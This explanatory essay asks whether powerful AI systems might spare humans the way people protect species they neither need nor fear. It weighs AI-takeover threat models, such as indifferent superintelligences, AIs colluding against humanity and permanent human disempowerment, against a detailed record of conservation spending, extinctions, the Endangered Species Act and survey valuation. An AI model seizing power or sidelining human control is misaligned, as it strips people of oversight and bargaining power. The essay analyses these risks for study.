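# Conservation and animal welfare as protection of parties the powerful do not need

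## What does the argument from conservation and pets claim?

The argument from conservation and pets uses how humans treat other animals to suggest how AI systems might treat people if the systems became far more powerful than people. People could wipe out almost any large species, yet they set land aside for some endangered ones and feed cats and dogs that do no work. These animals cannot retaliate if people treat them worse. Perhaps AI systems would likewise leave people alive, even without needing them or having anything to fear from them.

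Many writers draw a warning from the same record. Elon Musk told Axios in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* (2018) that once humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the others into a very small habitat. The animal-advocacy group Rise for Animals says in *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026) that people fear being treated by AI exactly as they already treat animals.

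Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems want what people want them to want), defends the comparison by arguing that humans care a little about weaker creatures they do not need, and that AI systems may care a little about humans in the same way. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded that institute, argues that sparing humanity could take very little of an AI's resources and still not happen, because the AI would also have to want to do it.

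### The argument in steps

1. Humans hold overwhelming power over other species.
2. Humans protect some species and some individual animals that they neither need nor fear.
3. So one party can have overwhelming power over another, and no dependence on it, without destroying it.
4. So AI systems with that kind of power over humans might spare them.

Steps 1 to 3 are a proof by example, so one good example is enough. Most of the work is checking that people do not need what they protect. If people protected pandas only for the tourist money, or wetlands only for the clean water, these would be cases of need, and step 2 would require other support.

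Step 4 follows from step 3 only if an AI could have the sort of motive that conservationists have. This motive can be called a residual preference, meaning a weak wish that another party survive or do well, held for its own sake and ranked below most other aims. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a companion page to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares object mainly to this premise. They expect AI systems to end up with strange and complicated desires of their own. They regard the urge to preserve nature as a quirk of human history and see no particular reason to expect it in a machine. Christiano answers that preferences form messily and that there are many ways a mind could end up caring slightly about the civilization that built it.

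### Need, fear and care

A strong party can have three reasons to spare a weak one. It may need the weak party, as a dairy farmer needs cows. It may fear retaliation, as a large state may from a small but well-armed neighbour. Or it may care about the weak party, like someone who keeps feeding a horse too old to ride.

Horses are an example of animals that people stopped needing but still cared about. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile, and that the remaining horses are there because some people like having them around. People keep far fewer horses for that reason than they did when they needed them. Soares accepts that an AI which enjoyed having humans around in this way would not kill them, but thinks nobody knows how to build one.

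Indifference alone is not a fourth reason to expect an AI to spare people, even if it wanted nothing they have and had the rest of the large solar system to use. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) imagines an AI that encloses the Sun in collectors to capture its energy. Leaving a gap so that daylight still reaches Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky presents the analogy as a narrow one. It rebuts the claim that humanity would be saved merely because an AI would give up so little, but it leaves open whether an AI would want to spare humanity.

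The economics of the three reasons can be made fairly exact. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and an AI dividing one unit of resources. Let *x* be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce with no human cooperation, so that 1 − θ is what it would lose if people stopped cooperating. Let γ be the damage people could do if negotiations failed, again as a fraction of the AI's full output. An AI that does not care about people at all will prefer a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

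*x* < (1 − θ) + γ.

The first term on the right is need and the second is fear. Suppose people require a tenth of all resources. An AI that would lose 30% of its output without them may still be better off giving them that share. An AI that would lose only 5% would not be, unless people could also destroy more than another 5%. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that both terms shrink as AI improves, because machines take over the remaining human jobs and any fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller part of a growing total. If both reach zero, no positive share satisfies the condition, and people keep their old standard of living only if the AI gives some weight to their welfare.

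Human industry would run as well without pandas, and pandas can do nothing to it. Conservation interests people who worry about AI because it seems to show the powerful caring for others they neither need nor fear.

### Being useful and being able to bargain

Being useful to AI systems would protect people less than it seems to. People may well stay useful for a long time, as many people reply, but they could still lack bargaining power, which is the ability to gain better treatment by withholding something the other side wants or making it worse off. A cow is useful but cannot withhold her milk, so her usefulness explains why the farmer keeps her but does little to improve how she lives.

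Unlike cows, people can strike, but a strike works only if the other side can't get what it needs elsewhere. In Mohseni's model, when several identical groups of people can each supply what the AI depends on, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no deal, however badly the AI needs the input. Having no deal can be worse than life before AI, since an AI that outbids people for land and energy makes them poorer without attacking them. A group that jointly controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of advanced chips, would do much better. But only that group would have this leverage, and everyone else would depend on how it chose to treat them.

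Yudkowsky makes the same point about comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The principle is sound, but textbooks calculate the gains on the assumption that both parties go on existing. The calculation does not show that a horse's work is worth the hay it eats, or that a conquered people's labour is worth more to the conqueror than their land.

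The most careful case on the other side comes from Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, who assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight at all and wants zinc that people own. Thompson then takes away people's protections one at a time:

- While a government can punish theft, the AI trades, provided that punishing costs people less than putting up with the theft would. Otherwise the threat is empty.
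- If nobody can punish the AI but people can move to a rival AI's territory, a patient AI takes only a moderate cut, because taking everything would drive its producers away.
- If people cannot leave either, a patient AI still takes only a cut, since people who have lost everything mine less zinc the next year.
- If the AI has just one chance to grab, people can produce no more than they need to live on. An AI that wants more than that has to pay in advance.

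People have bargaining power if they can punish, leave or stop work, but those trapped under a single AI have none, and in that version of the model they make no choices. Their protection depends on the AI's calculation of its own gain. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything once, *T* what it gets each year from a steady tax, *s* the yearly take after it has ruined its producers, and δ the value it puts on next year's zinc relative to this year's. It taxes rather than plunders if δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. With made-up values of 10 for *S*, 4 for *T* and 1 for *s*, it taxes if δ is at least two thirds. The inequality doesn't include human welfare, so a tax that left miners just enough to keep mining would satisfy it.

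Thompson has shown that an uncaring AI need not destroy people who are useful to it, which corrects the idea that power plus bad goals must end in catastrophe. But flight, taxation and payment in advance all depend on the AI wanting what people will keep producing. Thompson defends this assumption by comparative advantage, and the defence fails if machines can mine zinc for less than it costs to keep a miner alive. The argument from conservation is about what would happen to people in that case.

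### Bystanders to a balance of power

The discussion so far has considered one AI, or one at a time, but there may be many, each too strong for the others to conquer. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, distinguishes futures in which one AI controls everything from those in which many AI systems reach a fairly stable balance, and asks how far humanity or human values could survive in the second kind.

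A balance of power among AIs does not necessarily protect people, even if no AI can dominate the rest. The balance holds because its members can harm one another. One AI leaves another's data centres alone because the other would hit back. If it seizes farmland that people live on, the people cannot hit back, and another AI will step in only if it wants the land, needs those people, or cares about them. People in this position are bystanders, meaning that the contest affects them but they have no power in it.

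In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky gives a stark version with twenty superintelligences that have different goals, plus humanity. He expects the twenty to cooperate with each other and not with humanity, because they could check one another's commitments by reasoning about each other's code and people could not. Whether AI systems could do this is an open question, but the bystander problem doesn't depend on it, since even rivals who completely distrust each other have no reason to defend a party that brings them nothing.

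Rival AIs might compete to have people on their side, which is how the people Thompson describes gain from being able to move. In Mohseni's model, such competition raises the human share, but never above 1 − θ, the value of what people contribute. This helps people whom somebody needs, and an AI that cared about people could help the rest by making their safety a condition of its dealings with its rivals. But it would give up resources by doing so, and where AI systems that keep more resources grow faster, the ones that give nothing away will outgrow it unless someone penalizes them.

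Rivalry between AI systems may also be a danger in itself. Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argues that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions hold effectively all power, the most likely reason is conflict between powerful AI systems. A lead of a few days could decide who wins, so each system would grab resources or build at a speed that wrecks the human habitat. Soares expects less of this, arguing that a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly and cut the fighting short.

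### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People tend to confuse two conclusions. The weaker one is that destruction is not certain, because AI systems that neither need nor fear people might still let them live. The stronger one is that people would be safe.

The weak conclusion requires little evidence. One well-documented case of people protecting a creature they neither needed nor feared is enough to establish step 3, and the only other requirement is a real chance that AI systems would have a similar preference. Extinctions and factory farms do not refute the conclusion, because it does not require that the powerful always spare the weak.

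They count heavily against the strong conclusion. That conclusion would require a human record of protection that is reliable, covers unattractive species as well as attractive ones, and continues when it becomes expensive or when rivals are pressing. It would also require evidence that AI systems will have the preference strongly enough, and that the preference will be aimed at something people would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the last point even if everything else is granted. People rally to pandas but let the giant earwig die out unnoticed. Given the technology, many would alter the parasitic wasps whose larvae eat their way out of living hosts, and would call it an improvement. An AI that sincerely wanted to preserve humanity might likewise produce a new breed of humans without loneliness, or without music.

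The leading advocates on both sides avoid the extremes. Christiano, who defends the comparison, puts the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50%, and objects to people who put it at 99%. Soares's essay is about an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity, but in the discussion below it, Soares declines to rule out some small future for people, perhaps in something like a zoo. They disagree about how likely a slight preference is and how much it would be worth.

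One possible outcome satisfies the weak conclusion but not the strong one. AI systems with at least a slight regard for human welfare let humanity live, possibly in comfort, on a tiny part of the available resources and with no prospect of regaining control. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes this outcome as a likely result of present trends. People could live well for as long as the AI systems' regard for them lasted, but would have no means of enforcing it.

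## How far do people go to protect wild species?

People spend roughly 0.2 per cent of world output on protecting nature and have set aside about a fifth of the world's land for it. This has kept dozens of bird and mammal species from extinction. Over the same decades, farming, logging and drilling destroyed habitat on a far larger scale, and the United States made several exceptions to one of the strictest conservation laws ever written when following it became expensive.

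The weak conclusion requires only one example of people rescuing a species that nobody needs, but the strong conclusion depends on how much people give up for wild species and what happens when they have to give up more.

### Money and land

Nobody keeps complete accounts of what the world spends on wildlife, and estimates differ almost fivefold depending on what they include. The lowest comes from governments' reports under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a UN treaty with 196 members. The CBD's *Draft global report on collective progress* (2026) counts $186.4 billion from public and private sources from 2020 to 2023, or $46.6 billion a year. That is less than a quarter of the treaty's goal of $200 billion a year by 2030, though Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature* sets the four-year total beside the annual goal, which could make the goal seem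 nearly met. Actual spending is probably well above $46.6 billion a year, because many governments can't separate wildlife from the rest of their environmental budgets and only about half reported what they spend at home.

Andrew Deutz and colleagues, in the 2020 report *Financing Nature*, estimated that the world spent between $124 billion and $143 billion on conservation in 2019. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses a broader category, "nature-based solutions", which takes in mangroves planted against storm surges as well as national parks. A summary by one of UNEP's partners, the ELD Initiative's *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, gives $220 billion for 2023. World output that year was about $106 trillion, so even on this generous count the share is

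$220 billion ÷ $106,000 billion ≈ 0.0021, or 0.21%.

A household with an income of $50,000 that gave the same share would give about $105 a year. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates, using world output in the same years, and adds the public subsidies that UNEP classes as harmful to nature.

| What the figure covers | US dollars a year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Spending reported to the CBD, 2020–2023 average | 46.6 billion | 0.05% |
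| Conservation spending, 2019 (Deutz and colleagues) | 124–143 billion | 0.14–0.16% |
| Nature-based solutions, 2023 (UNEP) | 220 billion | 0.21% |
| Public subsidies that harm nature, 2023 (UNEP) | 2.4 trillion | 2.3% |

Governments pay about eleven times as much in harmful subsidies as everyone combined spends on nature-based solutions. Private investors put another $4.9 trillion into activities that damage nature, bringing the total in UNEP's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) to $7.3 trillion. This total is the source of the popular ratio of thirty dollars spent destroying nature for every dollar spent protecting it. The ratio compares spending, and a dollar of fuel subsidy is not a dollar's worth of damage. Governments pay these subsidies to keep fuel and food cheap, not to hurt wildlife, though they accept the damage.

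Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) pay to protect wildlife, but they put other needs first. Many told the CBD that biodiversity consistently loses out to security, food and infrastructure in their budgets. Members' domestic public spending on biodiversity rose in dollars between 2020 and 2023 but fell as a share of GDP.

Land protection is better documented than spending on conservation. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), protected and conserved areas grew from about 17% of the world's land in 2020 to just over 20% in 2025, and from about 18% of national waters to just over 20%. (The share of the whole ocean is much lower because countries have protected little of the high seas.) The treaty's goal is 30% of each by 2030. Existing national pledges would raise the share of land to only about 23%.

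The figures for land, a fifth, and output, a fifth of one per cent, measure different things. Governments often protect places that few people wanted to farm, and legal protection does not by itself stop logging. Some governments told the CBD that they might reach 30% on paper without the staff or management plans to make the protection effective. In a 2018 paper in *Science*, Kendall Jones and colleagues overlaid the world's protected land with maps of roads, farms, towns and other signs of human activity, and found that about a third of it was under intense pressure.

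### What protection has achieved

A fair test of whether protection helps animals compares what happened under protection with what would have happened without it. Counting parks and dollars does not show whether animals are better off, and a species that recovers under protection might have recovered anyway. *The positive impact of conservation action*, published by Penny Langhammer and colleagues in *Science* in 2024, pooled 186 studies containing 665 trials of measures such as removing invasive predators, restoring habitat and creating reserves. Each trial measured a change over time and compared it with a suitable case in which nobody had acted.

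In two thirds of the trials, the measure either improved the state of the species or ecosystem or slowed its decline. In one of the failures, protecting a stretch of sea in Australia left fewer seahorses, because octopuses and other predators thrived there too. The trials probably make conservation look somewhat more effective than it is, since scientists tend to run them where projects have money and attention. Two thirds is still a good record, though successes in conservation often only slow a decline.

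Friederike Bolam and colleagues asked a narrower question in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021). They listed species that had been close to extinction at some point since 1993, the year the CBD took effect. They gave specialists details of each species' numbers, threats and protection, and asked how likely the species would have been to die out if people had done nothing. The specialists made their estimates separately, then revised them after seeing one another's anonymous answers.

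Conservation prevented an estimated 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions. In the same period, 15 bird and mammal species died out, or very probably did. Without conservation, the number would have been 43 to 63, or 2.9 to 4.2 times as many. These figures are informed guesses about what would otherwise have happened, but some of the individual cases leave little doubt. The Puerto Rican parrot was down to 13 wild birds in 1975. Przewalski's horse vanished from the wild in the 1960s, and the herds now living in Mongolia descend from zoo animals.

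Both the Mongolian steppe and the world economy continued without Przewalski's horse for three decades, so the horse is a promising example for step 2 of the argument from conservation. However, a list of rescues is not enough to explain why people favour some species over others.

### Declines and extinctions

The best-known measure of wildlife loss is the Living Planet Index, which the conservation organization WWF and the Zoological Society of London produce. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) puts the average decline in monitored vertebrate populations at 73% between 1970 and 2022. Newspapers often misreport this as a loss of 73% of the world's wildlife, an error that Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (2026).

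A "population" here is a group of one species in one place, such as the herons on a particular lake. For each of 35,803 populations, the researchers calculate how fast the numbers have grown or shrunk. They then take a weighted geometric mean, which averages the proportional changes rather than the animals. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose one population falls from 1,000 animals to 50 and another rises from 1,000 to 1,460. The first is now 0.05 times its old size and the second 1.46 times. The geometric mean is

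√(0.05 × 1.46) ≈ 0.27,

an average decline of 73%. But the total number of animals has gone from 2,000 to 1,510, a fall of about 25%, and half of the populations are growing.

Ritchie reports that 50% of the monitored populations were declining, 43% were increasing and 7% were stable. A few steep declines can strongly affect the average. In a 2020 paper in *Nature*, Brian Leung and colleagues removed the 2.4% of populations with the steepest falls from an earlier version of the data, and the average trend turned slightly upwards. Those falls are real, but wildlife is collapsing in some places and doing tolerably in others. Knowing this is more useful to anybody deciding where to spend money than a picture of uniform decline.

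Different editions of the index are also not comparable, because researchers keep adding populations, and each addition changes the whole trend since 1970. The index showed a decline of 69% in the 2022 report and 73% in the 2024 and 2026 reports, but this does not mean that wildlife declined by four points in two years and then stabilized. The index also leaves out insects, other invertebrates and plants, which make up most species.

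By October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed 172,620 species for its Red List and classed 48,646 of them, or 28%, as threatened with extinction. Its assessors have not picked species at random, so the groups they have covered almost completely are a better guide. Roughly 41% of amphibians, a quarter of mammals and an eighth of birds are threatened. The October 2025 update moved the green turtle from "endangered" to "least concern" after decades of protection for its nesting beaches, and listed the slender-billed curlew as extinct.

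How fast species are disappearing is disputed. WWF puts the documented extinction rate at at least 100 times the rate before humans. Gerardo Ceballos and colleagues calculated in 2015 that the vertebrates lost in the previous century would have taken between 800 and 10,000 years to disappear at the natural rate. In *Unpacking the extinction crisis* (2025), Kristen Saban and John Wiens examined 912 recorded extinctions from the past 500 years and found that in several groups, including plants, arthropods and land vertebrates, the rate peaked about a century ago and has fallen since. Many of the species lost early lived on islands, where rats, cats and other introduced animals drove them extinct. Most species now in danger live on continents, and their main threat is habitat loss.

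These findings are compatible, because the extinction rate can be far above the natural one and still lower than it was in 1920. Saban and Wiens object to projecting the island extinctions into the future. They seem right about that, because the islands' most vulnerable species are already gone and the cause of extinctions has changed.

The official count of extinctions is almost certainly much too low. Assessors wait years, often decades, before they declare a species extinct, and they cannot record the loss of a species that nobody had described. Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine (2022) extrapolated from land snails, which leave their shells behind as evidence, and estimated that between 7.5% and 13% of all known species may have died out since 1500. That would be at least 150,000 species, while fewer than a thousand are officially recorded as extinct. Snails may be unusually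 vulnerable because so many of them live on a single island or hillside, so the estimate could be much too high.

### Habitat loss as a side effect

Most people who destroy habitat have nothing against the animals in it. Someone who clears a forest for soy or cattle wants the field. In a 2016 comment in *Nature*, Sean Maxwell and colleagues analyzed the recorded threats to 8,688 species that were threatened or close to it. Farming endangered 62% of them. Hunting, fishing and logging, in which people intend to take something living, endangered 72%, and many species faced both threats. Nearly half of the world's habitable land is now farmland.

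Wilderness, meaning land with almost no sign of farms, roads or towns, has shrunk in the same way. James Watson and colleagues mapped it in 2016 and found that about a tenth had disappeared since the early 1990s. The lost land covered 3.3 million square kilometres, an area as large as India. Roughly 30 million square kilometres remained, a little under a quarter of the world's land. Over those years, wilderness was lost faster than governments protected it in new reserves.

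This part of the human record should most worry people who hope AI systems will have a mild regard for them. Someone who prefers that parrots exist will not shoot the last one, since sparing it requires no sacrifice, but will protect the parrots' forest only if that preference is stronger than the wish for a field. Very fast industrial expansion by AI systems would put people in the parrots' position, and it could go badly for them even if the systems disliked no one.

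### One law as its costs rose

When it was passed, the US Endangered Species Act of 1973 set hardly any limit on the cost of protecting species. The Senate passed it without a dissenting vote. It forbids federal agencies to carry out projects likely to wipe out a listed species, and anyone to kill or harm a listed animal. Most legislators were probably thinking of animals such as eagles and bears.

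The first major test of the Endangered Species Act involved the snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger. A biologist found it in 1973 in the Little Tennessee River, where the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, was building the Tellico Dam. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975. Law student Hiram Hill and other opponents of the dam sued, and in *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act protected the darter, even though Congress had put more than $100 million into the nearly finished dam. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost".

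Congress was not willing to put species first in every case. Within months it created the Endangered Species Committee, a small panel of senior federal officials and state representatives that can exempt a project if there is no reasonable alternative and the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of saving the species. People soon called it the God Squad. In a surprising first decision in January 1979, the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam, because the dam was a poor investment even counting only the cost of finishing it. Congress then exempted the dam anyway through a clause in a spending bill, and the TVA flooded the valley that November.

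The darter survived. Biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more, and in 2022 the government took the fish off the list. In 2025 researchers at Yale concluded that it was a population of another darter rather than a separate species. The most famous case in American conservation law may therefore have been about a fish that was not in danger of extinction. Neither the Court nor Congress knew this, so their decisions are still good evidence of how much they were prepared to give up.

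The Endangered Species Act has worked well at preventing extinction. Of about 1,700 species listed since 1973, only 32, or less than 2%, have gone extinct, according to *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not* (Bittel, 2026), an article for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigns for the law and litigates under it. Some of the others would have survived without help, and only a few dozen have recovered enough to leave the list. But the bald eagle, the American alligator and the California condor are among the species that came back.

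In the decades before 2026, the God Squad granted only two exemptions, one for a dam in Wyoming in 1979 and one for 13 timber sales in spotted-owl forest in Oregon in 1992. On 31 March 2026 it exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico, where about 50 Rice's whales remain. This exemption is much broader in scope than the Tellico case, which concerned a single dam. The committee met for 15 minutes and voted unanimously, according to Wyner (2026), in *Don’t let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species*, a page by the campaign group Earthjustice Action.

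The exemption had legal effects almost at once. Environmental groups had been suing over a 2025 government analysis of how Gulf drilling affects endangered species, arguing that it repeated the errors of an earlier one. In June a federal judge in Maryland dismissed their case as moot after the exemption, as Farah reports in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (2026). The groups are still challenging the exemption in Washington, and some House Democrats have introduced a bill to reverse it. In November campaigners sued over an August auction of drilling rights across 81.2 million acres of the Gulf. They were already fighting two earlier sales in court, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Third Gulf Oil Lease Sale Held Without Environmental Review* (2026).

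The government's new reading of the word "harm" may matter more than the exemption. The Act makes it illegal to "harm" a listed animal, and for most of the law's history the government read this to include destroying habitat in a way that kills or injures the animals living there. Timber companies challenged that reading and lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court in 1995. On 10 July 2026 the Trump administration abandoned it. Companies can now drill, mine or log in a listed species' habitat so long as they do not kill or injure the animals themselves (Associated Press, *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife*, ABC News, 2026).

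The administration argues that it has returned to the law Congress passed, and that the old reading intruded on private property. Stevenson (2026), in *Trump admin narrows Endangered Species Act protections*, explains that the 1995 ruling relied partly on a doctrine that required judges to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and that the Supreme Court dropped this doctrine in 2024. But Justice John Paul Stevens also wrote in 1995 that the ordinary meaning of "harm" naturally covers habitat destruction that actually injures or kills animals, an argument that does not depend on deference.

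Whatever its legal merits, the new reading removes protection where protection costs businesses the most. Few businesses need to shoot a listed owl, but many want to cut down the trees it lives in. Bittel compares spearing the last fish in a pond with filling in the pond. The new rule treats these differently, though both kill the fish, and most of the danger to wild species now comes from people destroying their habitat.

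This protection may not last. The first Trump administration loosened several of the Act's rules, the Biden administration restored them, and in March 2026 a judge threw out some Trump-era changes. Every move to weaken or strengthen the protection has come from people, whether voters, companies, judges, or campaigners who sue on behalf of animals. The protected species have no bargaining power, but they have powerful allies who win some of the time.

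### What countries agreed in Yerevan

The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026 to review their progress halfway through a plan they had adopted in 2022. The plan has 23 targets for 2030, including protecting 30% of land and sea and cutting harmful subsidies by $500 billion a year. The countries agreed that they would miss the targets unless they moved much faster.

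Governments have made the most progress where action costs them least. In the CBD's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026), governments rated 50% of their national goals on protected areas as achieved or on track, compared with 33% for finance and 26% for harmful subsidies. Because governments assessed their own progress, the true figures may well be lower.

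The conference produced nearly 50 decisions and a statement of priorities, the Yerevan Pathway, asking countries to deal with harmful subsidies and bring their budgets into line with the plan. The CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) also lists nearly $2 billion in new funding, including $500 million through a Species Recovery Alliance. The British government's *Biodiversity Finance Trends Dashboard 2025* (2025) puts the shortfall in global biodiversity spending at $700 billion a year, so the new money would cover about one day of it, even if donors paid it all at once.

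Rich countries promised poorer ones at least $20 billion a year for biodiversity by 2025. Estimates of how far they fell short vary. The Nature Conservancy's *Finance for nature is rising. Now it must scale* (2026) reports $18.9 billion in aid specifically for biodiversity in 2024, more than double the 2019 figure. The CBD found only $5.2 billion for 2023 in governments' own reports, which are incomplete. Protected areas in developing countries received about $1.1 billion in international funding in 2024 but need $6 billion a year by 2030, according to Mongabay's *Study warns of major funding gap for 30x30 biodiversity goal* (2025).

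Countries spent much of the two weeks in Yerevan negotiating over money. Some rich countries wanted emerging economies to start paying too. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) describes a compromise that lets any country that would like to become a donor "signal interest" in confidential talks before the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. Countries also agreed on criteria for a permanent way of financing the treaty after 2030, but did not create the new fund that many of the countries richest in wildlife have demanded since 2022. The previous conference set up a fund for companies to pay into when they use genetic data taken from nature, but contributions are voluntary, and two years later the fund is nearly empty.

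## Does conservation rest on preference or on need?

Most of what people protect in nature is also useful to them, so only part of the conservation record supports the comparison with AI. Identifying that part requires separating people's motives for protecting nature.

### Four motives

The economist John Krutilla introduced the standard division of the reasons people value nature in his 1967 paper "Conservation Reconsidered". People may use nature, want to keep the option of using it later, or simply be glad that it exists (*Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50*, *Resources* magazine, 2017). Economists now usually treat ecosystem services, such as pollination and flood control, as a separate kind of use.

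Direct use includes hunting, fishing and sightseeing. Since 1934 American duck hunters have had to buy a federal stamp every year, and the government has spent the money on millions of acres of wetland. Tourists pay for many parks. According to *Tourism and the Conservation of Critically Endangered Frogs*, protected areas in poorer countries get too little money from their governments and increasingly have to fund themselves.

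In a 1916 treaty, the United States and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to protect migratory birds. One stated reason was an ecosystem service: the birds ate insects that damaged crops and forests. Campaigners may have cared less about the insects than they claimed. Banzhaf (2017) quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold as saying that ornithologists defended songbirds with "distinctly shaky evidence" that insects would otherwise eat people up, because only economic evidence counted. If Leopold was right, some conservation that was justified by need was really motivated by preference.

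A species may turn out to be useful, as the rosy periwinkle of Madagascar did when chemists found cancer drugs in it. A House committee made this argument for the Endangered Species Act in 1973, and the Supreme Court quoted the committee in the snail darter case.

The last motive is existence value, or what people would pay for a species or place to exist even if they never use or see it. Krutilla noted that many people like knowing that wilderness remains in North America, though they would be appalled to find themselves in it. The Convention on Biological Diversity begins by recognizing the "intrinsic value" of biological diversity. The Endangered Species Act, which is much stricter, mentions only the value of species to the American people, such as their beauty and scientific interest.

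Only existence value corresponds to a residual preference, and only imperfectly. Someone who will never see a whale may want whales to survive so that their grandchildren can see one. Economists count this as "non-use" value, although it comes from concern for the grandchildren.

### Mutual benefit as a rival explanation

A powerful animal may leave a weaker one alone because both gain. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves wander through herds of gelada monkeys and rarely attack the young, which would be easy prey. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wolves caught rodents in 67% of attempts when hunting among the monkeys and 25% when hunting elsewhere. People have a similar arrangement with honeybees. If most conservation were like this, it would rest on need rather than care.

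Usefulness explains the protection of only a few species. David Kleijn and colleagues collected records of wild bees on crops around the world for a 2015 paper in *Nature Communications*. About 2% of the bee species made almost 80% of the visits, and threatened species hardly ever appeared. A government that wanted bees only for crop pollination would have little reason to save the rare ones.

Usefulness can also end abruptly. Taylor Ricketts and colleagues calculated in 2004 that bees from two patches of forest were worth about $60,000 a year to a Costa Rican coffee farm. Douglas McCauley reported in a 2006 essay in *Nature* that coffee prices had since fallen and the farm had switched to pineapples, which don't need bees, so the forest's pollination was now worth nothing to it.

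### The quarrel among conservationists

McCauley was taking sides in an old dispute. In the early twentieth century Gifford Pinchot, the first head of the US Forest Service, wanted to conserve forests and rivers for people to use. John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club, wanted to protect wild places from people. They disagreed over Hetch Hetchy, a valley in Yosemite National Park that San Francisco wanted for a reservoir, and in 1913 Congress approved the city's plan.

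Economists mostly sided with Pinchot, so people who loved wild places found any economic defence of nature too narrow. According to *Considering John Krutilla and the Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (2016), Krutilla answered that a preference for leaving a place alone is as much an economic preference as a wish to develop it, since either choice means giving something up.

The argument revived around 2012, when Peter Kareiva and Michelle Marvier urged conservationists to concentrate on nature that benefits people, partly to win over those who had not responded to appeals to wilderness. Michael Soulé, a founder of conservation biology, replied that this would abandon the many species that don't benefit people.

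Appeals to usefulness can recruit people who do not care about frogs, but they give no reason to keep the frogs once something else does the same job. Conservationists who love nature for its own sake keep talking about clean water and crop yields because they think governments and voters need to hear it. They may be underestimating their audience, but if they are right, existence value alone does not persuade most of the people who pay for conservation.

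### How economists measure existence value

People can value the existence of whales without buying anything, so this existence value barely shows up in market data. Economists estimate it with surveys, a method called contingent valuation. In a typical modern survey, researchers describe a threat and a government plan to deal with it, then ask people whether they would vote for the plan if it raised their taxes by a certain amount, which varies from person to person. The share who say yes falls as the amount rises, and researchers use this pattern to estimate how much a household would pay.

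The method became a legal weapon in 1989. In March the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and in July a federal court ruled that governments could claim compensation for lost non-use value. Alaska paid for a survey, led by the economist Richard Carson, in which the median household was willing to pay about $31 to prevent another such spill. With about 91 million households, this comes to

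$31 × 91 million ≈ $2.8 billion.

*Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012) notes that economists working for Exxon put the loss from cancelled recreation at $4 million. If both figures were right, almost all of the public's loss was to people who would never have gone there. Exxon eventually paid about $1 billion for damage to natural resources and roughly $2 billion for response and restoration.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

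Exxon also paid for research into whether such surveys could be trusted. The best-known result is in Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. Shoppers at two malls near Atlanta read about migrating waterfowl that died after landing in waste-oil ponds hundreds of miles away, then wrote down the most their household would pay to cover the ponds. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The researchers analyzed 855 answers.

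| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The small differences between the groups could easily have been due to chance. William Desvousges later wrote that the result surprised him because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

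The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that results like this arise because people who answer these surveys are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. Someone can get that satisfaction from helping birds without asking how many. On this reading, the preference is real but depends very little on the number of birds.

Defenders of the method blame the questionnaire, which also told people what share of all the birds the covers would save. Carson notes that the three shares were described as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Anyone who cared about the survival of the population had little reason to answer differently for each. When Michael Hanemann repeated the survey in a similar setting with shares of 1% and 10%, people offered clearly more for the larger one.

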